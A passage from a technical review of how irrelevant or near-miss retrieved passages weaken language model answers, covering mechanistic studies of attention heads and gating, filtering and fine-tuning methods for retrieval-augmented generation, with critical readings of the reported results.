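A token that appears in the prompt becomes more likely as an answer, even if it has nothing to do with the question. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment. They found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even when the only context was a random word such as "Promotion". Such words usually start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and putting them in the prompt can make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

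Context that does not contain the answer can still help a model find it. Given the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" when the prompt was preceded by a sentence saying that Russians speak Russian.

In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a distracting sentence about another country's capital raised the wrong capital's average logit from 8.75 to 12.99 and the right capital's from 19.51 to 20.68. The gap between them shrank by about 3, which increased the wrong capital's probability relative to the right one's by a factor of roughly 20. The right capital still ranked first throughout the test set, so entrainment alone did not cause errors on this easy task. For some other kinds of fact, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh, the remaining logit gap was only about 1.

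Niu and colleagues then searched for a small set of heads whose removal would most favour the right answer over the distracting one. For capitals, they found 36 such heads out of the model's 1,024. Setting these to zero widened the gap between the two answers on new examples to 13.20, more than the 10.76 measured without any distracting sentence. It lowered accuracy on spelling correction and translation by only 0.2 to 3 percentage points.

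The search found different heads for different kinds of fact, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to each kind. Zheng and Shi (2026) dispute this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They tested 19 kinds of fact by putting a related fact that didn't answer the question before it, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before a question about China's capital. In about three quarters of their test cases, the model favoured the right answer without the added sentence, and adding it cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5. The average cut in these cases was 3.86.

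Zeroing 80 heads found by searching all 19 kinds of fact together restored 1.46 times the lost lead, slightly more than the 1.40 from separate searches. Of these heads, 75 also turned up in at least one separate search. Zeroing heads that the separate searches rarely selected restored almost nothing. Much of the mechanism therefore seems to be shared across kinds of fact, which matters for RAG because a single prompt can mix many of them. However, Zheng and Shi measure only the lead of the right answer over one wrong one. They do not report how often zeroing the heads turned a wrong answer into a right one, and they did not test retrieved passages.

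### How unrelated text weakens the right answer

Entrainment explains why a wrong answer gains support, but the right answer can also lose support. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced this loss in five open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. They illustrated it by placing different texts before "The capital of Germany is".

| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
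|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The study is about text like the sentences on computers, which a retriever would seldom rank highly for this question. The sentence about France is also out of scope, but it raises support for Berlin, perhaps because it shows that the answer should be a capital city. The averages from Niu and colleagues show the same pattern. A near-miss may therefore do harm by raising support for the wrong answer more than for the right one, while unrelated text lowers support for the right answer without suggesting another. The counterfactual sentence about Munich suggests a wrong answer and also lowers support for the right one. The heads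 involved in processing unrelated text may not be the ones that matter for near-misses.

Kukreja and colleagues found that the associations MLPs add at the token "Germany" stay nearly the same when an irrelevant sentence comes first, so the model apparently does not lose its information about Germany. But MLPs also add associations at "Computers", a token in the irrelevant sentence.

Some heads then copy the irrelevant words to the final position, where the model predicts the answer. Copying often depends on a repeated cue. If a prompt contains "A B" and later "A" again, induction heads make "B" more likely. When Kukreja and colleagues removed the first "A", a separate set of copying heads kept 7% to 26% of their support for "B", while the induction heads kept at most 4%. They call copying that survives without the cue "parroting". It does not seem to be what weakens the right answer, since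 blocking these heads' attention to the irrelevant text changed the right answer's logit by at most about 0.1.

Other heads, in the middle layers, locate answers in the context. They gave unrelated text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for the right answer in a matching sentence. But they also attended strongly to wrong answers of the right type, such as another city, even without a matching sentence around them, so they would filter out "Computers" but probably not "Paris".

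The researchers next replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the network, at the final position, with their outputs for the question alone. In four models, this restored 41% to 90% of the support that the right answer had lost. It did not work in Qwen, where short irrelevant text had already raised support for the right answer. The replacement also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a gold sentence in the same four models, and 33% in Qwen, because the substitute outputs come from a prompt with no context and so contain nothing from the gold sentence.

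### Intrusion heads and the ten-head mask

To find a more selective target, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

s = average of a × max(0, c_without − c_with)

Here a is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and the two values of c are the head's direct contributions to the right answer's logit without and with that text. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the sentence about computers, and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Its score for that prompt is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.12. If its contribution had stayed at 0.5, its score would be zero.

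The highest-scoring heads, which the paper calls intrusion heads, also began to promote words from the irrelevant text. The score does not count support for those words, so this finding does not depend on how the researchers chose the heads. The heads supported the right answer less, mostly because the question's own tokens contributed less. In GPT-2 XL, the selected heads' combined contribution fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of this came directly from the irrelevant text. The drop was much smaller when the comparison was with neutral filler instead of no text, so part of it may come from having any extra text in the prompt.

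In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 20 highest-scoring heads was among the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. This does not show that the two mechanisms are separate, because two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average.

In the practical test, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of each model's heads, from attending to the context. They chose these heads once for each model using simple factual questions, leaving out heads that help retrieve answers from gold sentences, and blocked the same ones on four other tasks. Two were school arithmetic problems with irrelevant statements added. The others were HotpotQA with added Wikipedia paragraphs that did not support the answer, and PubMedQA with added irrelevant medical abstracts. On average, blocking these heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the added text. Blocking the top 20 heads,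 including some that retrieve good evidence, recovered only 31%.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the entire residual stream at the final position with its state from the prompt without the distracting text. This recovered 97.6%. The high figure is not very surprising, because in most of the models only two layers remained after the replacement, and by that point the next token is probably almost determined. The method also requires running the clean prompt, and a system that had the clean prompt could simply use its answer.

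The averages hide uneven results. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA in percent. It was 68 without any added paragraphs.

| Added paragraphs | No intervention | Ten heads masked | Final state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 44 | 66 |
| 6 | 22 | 56 | 60 |
| 8 | 18 | 47 | 62 |

The mask had no effect with four paragraphs, and the masked model did better with six than with four. Mistral's results had a similar pattern, which the paper does not explain.

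It is also unclear whether the mask works by restoring lost support for the right answer. On the factual questions, short irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit in Llama by 1.45, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. Long irrelevant text lowered it by 1.88, and masking raised it by only 0.015. In a related test, the prompt contained both a gold sentence and an irrelevant one. Masking 20 intrusion heads' attention to both sentences made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. RAG prompts usually mix relevant and irrelevant text in this way, and the mask cannot separate them.

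*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the heads that copy from a long document change from one generated token to the next, and that other heads cannot fully replace the ones active at a given step. A fixed mask chosen using one-word answers may therefore block heads that a longer answer needs.

### Attention interference between similar records

Near-misses could also do harm by drawing attention away from the gold passage. An attention head scores each item and weights it in proportion to the exponential of its score. Suppose a gold passage competes with one other passage. If the other passage's score is 5 lower, the gold passage keeps 99% of the attention. If it is only 1 lower, the gold passage keeps 73%. A second passage that close reduces the gold passage's share to 58%, and a third to 48%, so the first close passage reduces it the most. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) uses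 a similar analysis to explain why a small amount of hard distracting text matters so much, and cites earlier findings that accuracy is higher when the gold passage gets more attention.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, prove a limit for a simplified model with one gold item and N distractors, whose scores vary independently. If even one distractor scores high enough, the gold item gets too little attention and accuracy falls to some base level a₀. Accuracy is then at most

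a₀ + (1 − a₀) qᴺ

where q is the probability that a single distractor stays below the threshold. With q = 0.99 and a₀ = 0, the limit is 90% for 10 distractors, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. To keep accuracy high, the gold item's score has to grow roughly with the square root of log N. N counts only the items similar enough to compete, so a long prompt full of unrelated text need not be a problem.

To test this, they gave models 300 short records about fictional characters and asked for one fact. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated. When the other records all had the same format as the right one, as in "X's castle is Y", its accuracy fell to 88.9%. GPT-4.1's fell from 100% to 96.7%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, so its errors do not look like a failure to find the record. More than a third of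 the calls to Claude failed and are excluded from these figures, which could bias the result. The experiment did not measure attention in either model.

Ghaffari and colleagues measured attention in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. The distractors' scores did not follow the assumed distribution, although the highest ones were mostly about as large as predicted. Gemma answered correctly in all of these trials, so the interference they measured was not enough to cause errors. In a further test, they gave Gemma 50 distractors, some of which were identical to the gold sentence except for the number. Accuracy fell from 100% to 67% with one such sentence and to 33% with two. Nothing in the prompt indicated which number was right, so guessing would give 50% and 33%. The test therefore shows the effect of ambiguous evidence and provides little information about attention.

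### Steering between copying and recall

Steering adds a vector to the network, unlike masking, which removes something from it. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) uses 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact to build a vector that pushes a model towards copying from the context or towards its parametric knowledge. One example concerns Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica. A relevant but false sentence places it in the Americas, and an irrelevant sentence mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the model's average internal state at the wrong answer's tokens in the irrelevant sentences, minus the same average in the relevant but false ones.

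Adding the vector marks the context as irrelevant for the rest of the network, so the model should answer from what it learned in training. Subtracting it should have the opposite effect. The researchers tested this on questions that a model could answer with either the true answer or the false one, depending on the context. The percentages below are the best results on PopQA.

| | From copying to recall | From recall to copying |
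|---|---|---|
| Strength of the vector | +30 | −3 |
| Where it works | Only at the wrong answer's tokens | At the wrong answer, the subject or the last token |
| Effect on fluency | Sharp loss | Small loss |
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall because it takes a weaker intervention, works from more places and disturbs the text less. Attempts to induce it do not succeed more often, however (last two rows). The tenfold difference in strength is approximate because they tried no value between 3 and 30.

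One proposed explanation is that inducing copying only requires strengthening attention to a word already in the prompt. Inducing recall requires breaking an established connection first, and then the model's own, weaker signal has to determine the answer. In Gemma, adding the vector at the wrong answer reduced later attention to it and increased attention to the subject of the question. Adding the vector at the last token made copying less frequent but did not restore the true answer, because the false answer had already influenced the result.

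The prompt may account for some of the asymmetry. It made copying the default by telling the models to use their own knowledge only if the answer was not in the context. The experiment shows that adding the vector is enough to change many answers, but not that the models use the same direction to choose between context and memory without steering, and the loss of fluency at +30 suggests an unnatural state. Steering towards recall would presumably also make a model ignore correct passages, so a system would still need a way to identify the wrong ones.

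### Training selected neurons and layers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, use measurements inside the network to decide which parts to train. Their method, NeuRIT, measures neurons, the individual units inside MLPs. For about 400 HotpotQA questions, they estimated how much each neuron's response to a relevant or an irrelevant document affected the prediction. Each kind of document had about 7,000 candidate neurons, and 6,240 were candidates for both. After stricter selection, Llama-3-8B had 100 neurons associated with relevant documents, 100 with irrelevant ones and 30 with both.

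Training has two stages. The first uses prompts in which every document is irrelevant, and teaches the model to stop without answering. It trains only the 100 neurons for irrelevant documents. The second uses prompts that can mix useful and irrelevant documents, and teaches the model to summarize only the relevant parts. It trains all 230 neurons, plus all of the three layers that have the most neurons for irrelevant documents or for both kinds. In Llama-3-8B, these are the last three layers.

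Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets rose from 60.1% to 66.3%. On Natural Questions, it rose from 79.2% to 86.7% when the retrieved text contained the answer and from 20.4% to 25.8% when it did not, so the model did not become more robust by ignoring good evidence. The second increase also shows that the model still answers some questions without supporting documents, although the first stage trained it not to.

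Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from. These averages cover five of the datasets.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 62.1 |
| First stage only | 61.2 |
| Second stage only | 66.4 |
| Both stages, second without the three layers | 61.8 |
| Both stages, second without the neurons | 68.2 |
| Both stages, layers chosen at random | 63.7 |
| Full method | 68.5 |

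The three layers account for nearly all of the improvement in the second stage, and the selected neurons add only 0.3 points. Teaching abstention alone did slightly worse than no training, probably because the model also abstained when some of the evidence was useful. The comparison with randomly chosen layers shows that the choice of layers matters, but a fairer comparison would train the last three layers to test whether the search for neurons was necessary. The results therefore support training a few well-chosen layers more than they support the idea that robustness lies in particular neurons.

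### Whether the findings apply to large models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models. The steering experiments used only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, the head-mask experiments used models of up to 8 billion, and the NeuRIT experiments used models of up to 14 billion. NeuRIT raised Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy from 65.4% to 68.0%. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research on how entrainment changes with model size also covers only small and medium models.

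Kukreja and colleagues replaced the final position's state in three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Llama-3.1-70B got the first token of the answer right in 57.8% of cases without the sentence, 40.8% with it and 65.6% after the replacement. Larger models can therefore suffer the same kind of damage, and replacing the state at the same position can reverse it. But the researchers did not identify the heads responsible or test the ten-head mask at this size.

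A list of heads selected in one model may not work even for a closely related model. When Kukreja and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version, only six of the ten selected heads were the same. With long irrelevant text, masking the tuned model's ten heads slightly lowered the correct answer's logit instead of raising it.

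## Gates that decide how much weight retrieved material gets

A gate sets the weight of retrieved material case by case, unlike a fixed mask on attention heads. Some gates adjust next-word probabilities, others screen passages before they reach the generator, and others control whether retrieval happens at all.

### From a fixed λ to one that depends on the neighbours

The nearest-neighbour model of Khandelwal and colleagues, with λ fixed at 0.25, had a perplexity of 16.12 on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The language model alone had a perplexity of 18.65. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word that comes next, so lower is better.

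Mixing in the neighbours' predictions raises the right word's probability only when the neighbours give that word a higher probability than the model does. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that this holds for every weight λ above zero. Because λ changes only the size of the gain or loss, a good gate has to make it large where the neighbours are better than the model and small where they are worse.

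Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, used similarity to predict which case applies. They sorted positions in a validation text by how closely the nearest stored context matched the current one, then divided them into 32 equal groups. For each group they chose the best-performing λ between 0.05 and 0.95. At test time, the system uses the λ of the group that the current similarity falls into. This lowered perplexity from 16.12 to 15.50. Measuring similarity by shared words instead of embeddings worked almost as well, at 15.54.

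Much of the gain came from near-duplicates. Drozdov and colleagues rebuilt the store without contexts that shared eight or more consecutive words with the evaluation text. Perplexity was then 18.05 with a fixed λ and 18.03 with the adaptive one, so using similarity to choose λ barely helped.

In *Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to make a similar choice for translation. Their system can also vary the number of neighbours. In one example with 32 neighbours, the closest ones gave the right word, "spreadsheet", but "table" won because it occurred more often among the rest.

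Their Meta-k network takes as input the distance to each neighbour and the number of different words among the nearest one, two, three and so on neighbours. It assigns a probability to each option of using 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on neighbours, up to a maximum, and the system averages the resulting predictions with these probabilities as weights. Using zero neighbours means using the translation model alone, so one minus the probability of zero neighbours replaces λ. In the "spreadsheet" example, the network can give a higher probability to using a small number of neighbours. It has only a few thousand parameters, and Zheng and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 sentences without changing the translation model.

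Average BLEU across four domains was 35.0 without retrieval, 45.3 with the best fixed number of neighbours and 47.1 with the Meta-k network. On computing texts, removing the distances from the network's input lowered BLEU by 2.4 points, and removing the word counts lowered it by 1.3. The most relevant test for false positives used a store from the wrong domain.

| Text to translate | Store | No retrieval | Fixed λ | Meta-k network |
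|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Computing | 40.0 | 25.8 | 37.8 |
| Computing | Medicine | 38.4 | 15.8 | 30.1 |

The network recovered 84% of the loss on medical texts and 63% on computing texts. It could have recovered all of it by always using zero neighbours. It probably didn't because it was trained with a store that matched the text, where neighbours usually help.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, replaced the network with a rule that needs no training:

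λ = ReLU(1 − d/τ)

Here d is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the neighbours have no influence when d is τ or more. Dai and colleagues set τ to 100.

In the earlier made-up example, the model alone gives "Steve" a probability of 0.6 and "Jason" 0.1. Suppose that correct neighbours give "Steve" 0.9 and "Jason" 0, and that wrong neighbours swap those two values.

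| Neighbours | Distance d | λ | "Steve" | "Jason" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and right | 20 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Close and wrong | 20 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Distant and wrong | 90 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The rule largely removes the influence of the distant neighbour, but it gives the close ones the same λ whether they are right or wrong. With these probabilities, wrong neighbours change the answer whenever d is below about 64. Biau and Boyer's theory implies this weakness for any trust based on distance alone. The Meta-k network has a little more information, because a store containing both names would produce more distinct words. But if every neighbour gives "Jason", their agreement makes the wrong name look more reliable.

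Dai and colleagues built a small store for each sentence from the most similar stored translations. With two translations per store, the rule raised average BLEU from 39.6 to 45.4, and with sixteen it raised it from 42.3 to 46.4. But on translations of the Koran it lowered the score by 0.8 and 1.0 points, most likely because it rejected useful neighbours. The same threshold τ may be too strict for texts whose best matches are further away.

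These gains are now mainly of historical interest, because most current systems put retrieved text into the prompt, where there is no λ to adjust. Later research on nearest-neighbour models has largely tried to reduce the resources they need. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that the Wikitext-103 store takes up nearly 500 GB even for a small GPT-2 model. It replaces the store with a network trained to imitate the neighbours' predictions, which leaves no distances for a gate to use.

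*ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate inside a language model. An encoder turns each retrieved token into a vector. The gate gives each vector a weight between 0 and 1, based on the vector and the model's current internal state, and the system adds the weighted vectors to that state. The evidence that this gate matters is weak. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing it lowered the average score on four datasets from 25.2 to 24.4 but improved the results on two of them. Removing a second set of weights, which seem to depend only on a token's position in the retrieved text, lowered the average by 3.0 points. The robustness test used random medical text as noise, which is much easier to recognise than a near-miss.

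### Corrective RAG's evaluator

A gate can reject the sentence about Jason Gerhardt only by comparing its content with the question. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained an evaluator to do this. The evaluator, a T5 model with 0.77 billion parameters, takes the question and one passage and outputs a relevance score between −1 and 1. The scores lead to one of three verdicts. The thresholds below are for PopQA, as reported in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026).

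| Verdict | Condition | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above 0.59 | The retrieved passages, filtered |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below −0.99 | Web search results, filtered |
| Ambiguous | Anything else | Both |

The system filters a text by cutting it into strips of a few sentences, scoring each strip with the same evaluator, dropping the irrelevant ones and joining the rest. ChatGPT turns the question into keywords for a web search, and the system gives priority to pages from sources such as Wikipedia.

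The training labels come from PopQA, which records the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. Yan and colleagues used these pages to find relevant passages and took irrelevant ones from other search results for the same question. These are hard negatives, so they should help the evaluator reject the Gerhardt sentence, which comes from the wrong person's page. Training on these labels is less likely to teach the evaluator to check anything else. A passage from the right page that gives the prime minister for 2002 could count as relevant to a question about 2012, and so could a counterfactual passage.

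Suppose the Gerhardt sentence is the highest-scoring passage for the Jason question. If it scores 0.7, the verdict is Correct, the system doesn't search the web, and the sentence probably reaches the generator. If it scores −0.5, the verdict is Ambiguous, so the system adds web results, which may name Steve Burton, and the filter may drop the sentence.

On PopQA, the evaluator judged the retrieval results correctly in 84.3% of cases, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT with three prompts. The evaluator had the advantage of training on PopQA's own labels, but it still misjudged about one case in six.

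The next table shows the percentage of PopQA questions answered correctly. The second model is the one from Self-RAG, the method described next.

| System | Llama-2-7B | Self-RAG's Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary RAG with web search added | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| Without the Ambiguous verdict | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Without filtering the retrieved passages | 49.8 | 54.2 |

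Web search alone accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the filter that removes irrelevant sentences, the system does about as well as ordinary RAG, so the filter seems to matter more than the verdicts on whole result sets.

### Self-RAG's verdicts on its own answers

Corrective RAG works with any generator, whereas *Self-RAG* (Asai et al., 2023) trains the generator itself to produce the verdicts as special tokens in its output. One token indicates whether retrieval would help, and a second indicates whether a passage is relevant. A third indicates whether the passage supports what the model has just written fully, partially or not at all, and a fourth rates the answer's usefulness from 1 to 5.

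GPT-4 first labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of token. Asai and colleagues trained a Llama-2-7B critic on these labels, and its output matched GPT-4's more than 90% of the time on most types. The critic then inserted labels into the 150,000 examples used to train the generator. The generator learned to predict the labels along with the ordinary text, so it doesn't need the critic when in use.

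If the probability of the token that calls for retrieval exceeds a threshold, the model reads each retrieved passage separately and writes a candidate sentence for it. A candidate's score is the probability of its text plus a weighted sum of the probabilities of the best verdicts on relevance (weight 1), support (weight 1) and usefulness (weight 0.5). The system can also discard every candidate marked as unsupported.

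The support token gives the model a second chance to catch the error about Jason. Even if the model marks the Gerhardt sentence as relevant, it should mark the answer as unsupported, because the sentence does not say that Gerhardt plays Jason. A false passage saying that Gerhardt plays Jason would pass both checks, because neither tests whether the passage is true.

On PopQA, the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model answered 54.9% of questions correctly. A model trained on the same examples with the passages and verdicts removed scored 48.7% when it received passages at test time. The difference includes the benefit of training with passages as well as that of the verdicts. Always using only the top passage caused a large drop on PopQA, and ignoring the support verdicts lowered results on ASQA, which requires longer answers with citations. Increasing the weight on the support verdicts made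 the citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

The method depends heavily on this training. When Yan and colleagues applied the Self-RAG procedure to a Llama-2-7B that had not learned to write the verdicts, the model scored 29.0% on PopQA, far below ordinary RAG.

### Compressing the passages into a summary

A summary can also act as a gate, because the generator never reads what the summary leaves out. Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, trained small T5 models to summarise five retrieved documents for a larger Llama model. If the search returns both the Gerhardt and Burton sentences, a good summary will mention only Burton.

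The training examples include documents that do not contain the answer and copies of correct documents in which a language model has replaced the answer with a wrong name or value. Kim altered at most one document per question, and only when at least two contained the answer, so that a correct one always remained. GPT-3.5 wrote each target summary from the correct documents alone, but the compressor had to produce it from the full set.

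To choose between a correct and an altered document, the compressor has to use its own knowledge or detect traces of the edit. A false document written by a person would not have these traces.

Kim compared this training with a version that used unaltered documents. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, first for training with the altered documents and then for training without them.

| Documents to summarise | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
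|---|---|---|---|
| One with the answer | 51.9 / 51.7 | 74.7 / 74.9 | 66.3 / 64.4 |
| The same plus an irrelevant one | 50.1 / 49.8 | 73.0 / 71.9 | 58.8 / 58.6 |
| The same plus an altered one | 49.1 / 47.7 | 70.2 / 68.8 | 54.0 / 53.8 |

Training on the altered documents raised scores by at most 1.4 points when the test included a bad document. On PopQA, an altered document still lowered the trained system's score by about 12 points. The larger benefit came from writing the target summaries only from documents that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, when at least one retrieved document contained the answer, 64% of Kim's summaries preserved it, compared with 50% for RECOMP, an earlier compressor. The other 36% of Kim's summaries omitted an answer that the retriever had found.

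### Deciding whether to retrieve

A system can avoid false positives altogether by not retrieving when the model can answer alone. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient k-Nearest-Neighbor Machine Translation with Dynamic Retrieval*, found that a gate's λ was an unreliable guide to when to skip retrieval. They tested an existing method that predicts λ before any search and skips the search when λ is small. They measured its decisions with F1, which combines the share of skipped searches that were unnecessary with the share of unnecessary searches that were skipped. F1 never exceeded 0.60 on any of five datasets with three thresholds.

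Retrieved neighbours can predict the right word as well as the model or better without being needed. In texts about computing, the neighbours gave the right word at least as much probability as the model did at 69.8% of positions. At 77.9% of those positions, however, the right word was already the model's first choice. Gao and colleagues counted retrieval as necessary only where the model's first choice was wrong and the right word was among the neighbours, which happened at 16.8% of positions. They therefore trained a separate classifier to predict these cases, using the model's confidence and two other internal measurements.

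For question answering, Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, propose a gate called TARG that requires no training. The model first writes 20 tokens of an answer without retrieval. If these tokens show enough uncertainty, the system retrieves five passages and starts again with them in the prompt. The recommended measure uses the gap g between the logits of the two most likely tokens at each step:

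U = average of exp(−g/3)

A gap of 6 contributes 0.14 to the average and a gap of 1 contributes 0.72. Using the average gap directly would not always lead to the same decisions, though the paper states that it would. Gaps of 0 and 6 give U = 0.57, while two gaps of 3 give 0.37, even though both pairs average 3. A few very uncertain tokens can therefore trigger retrieval even when the average gap is large.

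The next table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | TARG | Questions for which TARG retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80.8 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 0.1% |
| PopQA | 35.2 | 24.8 | 36.6 | 10.8% |
| Natural Questions | 53.8 | 48.6 | 57.6 | 0.8% |

Always retrieving made the model worse on all three datasets, by 5 to 13 points. TARG, a gate that rarely retrieves, avoids most of this loss. It also scored higher than never retrieving on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but most of that gain must come from some other difference between the runs. On TriviaQA, TARG retrieved for one question in a thousand, which could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points, yet the reported gain is 3.0. On Natural Questions, the limit is 0.8 points and the reported gain is 3.8.

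The results also depend on the measure and the model. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all possible tokens, triggered retrieval for 52.4% of the TriviaQA questions, and accuracy fell to 74.4%. The thresholds chosen for the logit gap ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 for a Qwen model and from 0.45 to 0.70 for Llama, so the threshold has to be set separately for each model.

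If Llama-2-13B's first 20 tokens on the Jason question are confident, TARG doesn't search, and the Gerhardt sentence causes no harm. If they are uncertain, the sentence goes into the prompt, because TARG scores only the model's draft, not the search results. A model that confidently names the wrong actor also fails, because the system never looks for the passage about Burton. Skipping the search can therefore protect correct knowledge from misleading passages, but it can also leave confident errors and outdated facts uncorrected.

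### The cost of rejecting good passages

All of these gates sometimes reject material that the generator needs. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) gives an idea of how often this could happen if a language model judged passages one at a time. It tested Microsoft's phi-4 on conversations for which people had already marked passages as useful or not. The model accepted 59% of the passages marked useful and 8% of those marked not useful.

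A filter with these error rates could do more harm than the passages it removes. In experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.6% of questions correctly with a gold passage alone and 73.9% after they added a hard distractor. If it could answer 30% without any passage, a filter that kept 59% of gold passages and 8% of distractors would reduce accuracy from 73.9% to about 60%, because losing a gold passage lowers accuracy far more than keeping a distractor does. The real loss might be smaller, since some gold passages in the conversations may answer a question only in combination with others.

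Training labels can cause some of these rejections. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* also examined cases where a dataset's labels wrongly implied that none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. With one strong retriever, 41% of these cases involved a document the dataset's makers had selected as a hard negative for the same question. An evaluator trained on such examples would learn to reject useful passages. Corrective RAG's labels carry a similar risk, because an article about another subject can still contain the answer.

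The usual reply is that a gate should reduce the weight of doubtful material instead of removing it. Self-RAG's scoring, which counts usefulness at half weight, shows how this can help. Suppose the candidate based on the Burton passage scores 0.4 for text probability, 0.9 for relevance and 0.8 for usefulness, but the model misjudges its support as only 0.3. Its total is 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.0. If the Gerhardt candidate scores 0.5 for text probability, 0.6 for relevance, 0.3 for support and 0.8 for usefulness, its total is 1.8. The right answer, from the Burton passage, still ranks first, whereas a hard rule against unsupported candidates could have discarded both.

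Yan and colleagues give a similar reason for the Ambiguous verdict. In early tests with only the Correct and Incorrect verdicts, the results depended too much on the evaluator's accuracy. But in the final system, removing the Ambiguous verdict lowered the score by less than one point. The verdict also isn't a soft weight in the sense that λ is, because it adds web results to the prompt without reducing the influence of a near-miss that passes the filter. The entailment check that Yoran and colleagues use to fall back on the model's own answer is also a hard filter.

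Soft weights have the opposite problem, since they let through some of what they should exclude. With a store from the wrong domain, translation with the Meta-k network was still worse than with the model alone. A hard gate that rejected the whole store would have avoided that loss. The better choice depends on how often the retriever finds good material and how well the generator can do without it. A generator can also learn to weigh retrieved material itself, from labelled examples or rewards, instead of relying on a separate gate.

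## Supervised training on good and bad retrievals

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model prompts paired with the right answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more likely. If every training prompt contains a gold passage, the model can do well by repeating a name of the right type from the passage. It doesn't have to check whether the passage answers the question, because in training it always does.

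Suppose a model that copies from its passage gives the name there a probability of 0.95. When the passage is right, the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, so training changes the model little. If the training data also pairs the question about Jason with the Gerhardt sentence, keeps "Steve Burton" as the target, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, about 90 times as large. To reduce it, the model has to learn something besides copying, such as comparing the passage with the question or answering from its parametric knowledge. Shuffled suggestions in translation rely on the same principle.

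Even without training, a few examples of successful retrieval in the prompt can make a model rely on irrelevant passages. Yoran and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on Natural Questions, putting a few solved questions before each item and pairing the item with a random passage. The model answered 28.2% of the items correctly when the solved questions had no passages, close to its 29.6% without retrieval. Accuracy fell to 17.2% when each solved question came with its top search result.

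### Mixed training on 1,000 questions

Yoran and colleagues took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and paired each with one passage. The passage was equally likely to be the top Google result, a low-ranked result (around ninth place), or the top result for a different question. The target was always the correct answer. Fine-tuning Llama-2-13B this way took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

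A random passage almost never contains the answer, so these examples train the model to answer from memory, or to guess if it doesn't know. To limit guessing, the researchers kept only questions that a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 could answer without retrieval. Llama-2-13B probably knows less than that model, and the researchers acknowledge that some answers may have been in neither the passage nor Llama-2-13B's weights.

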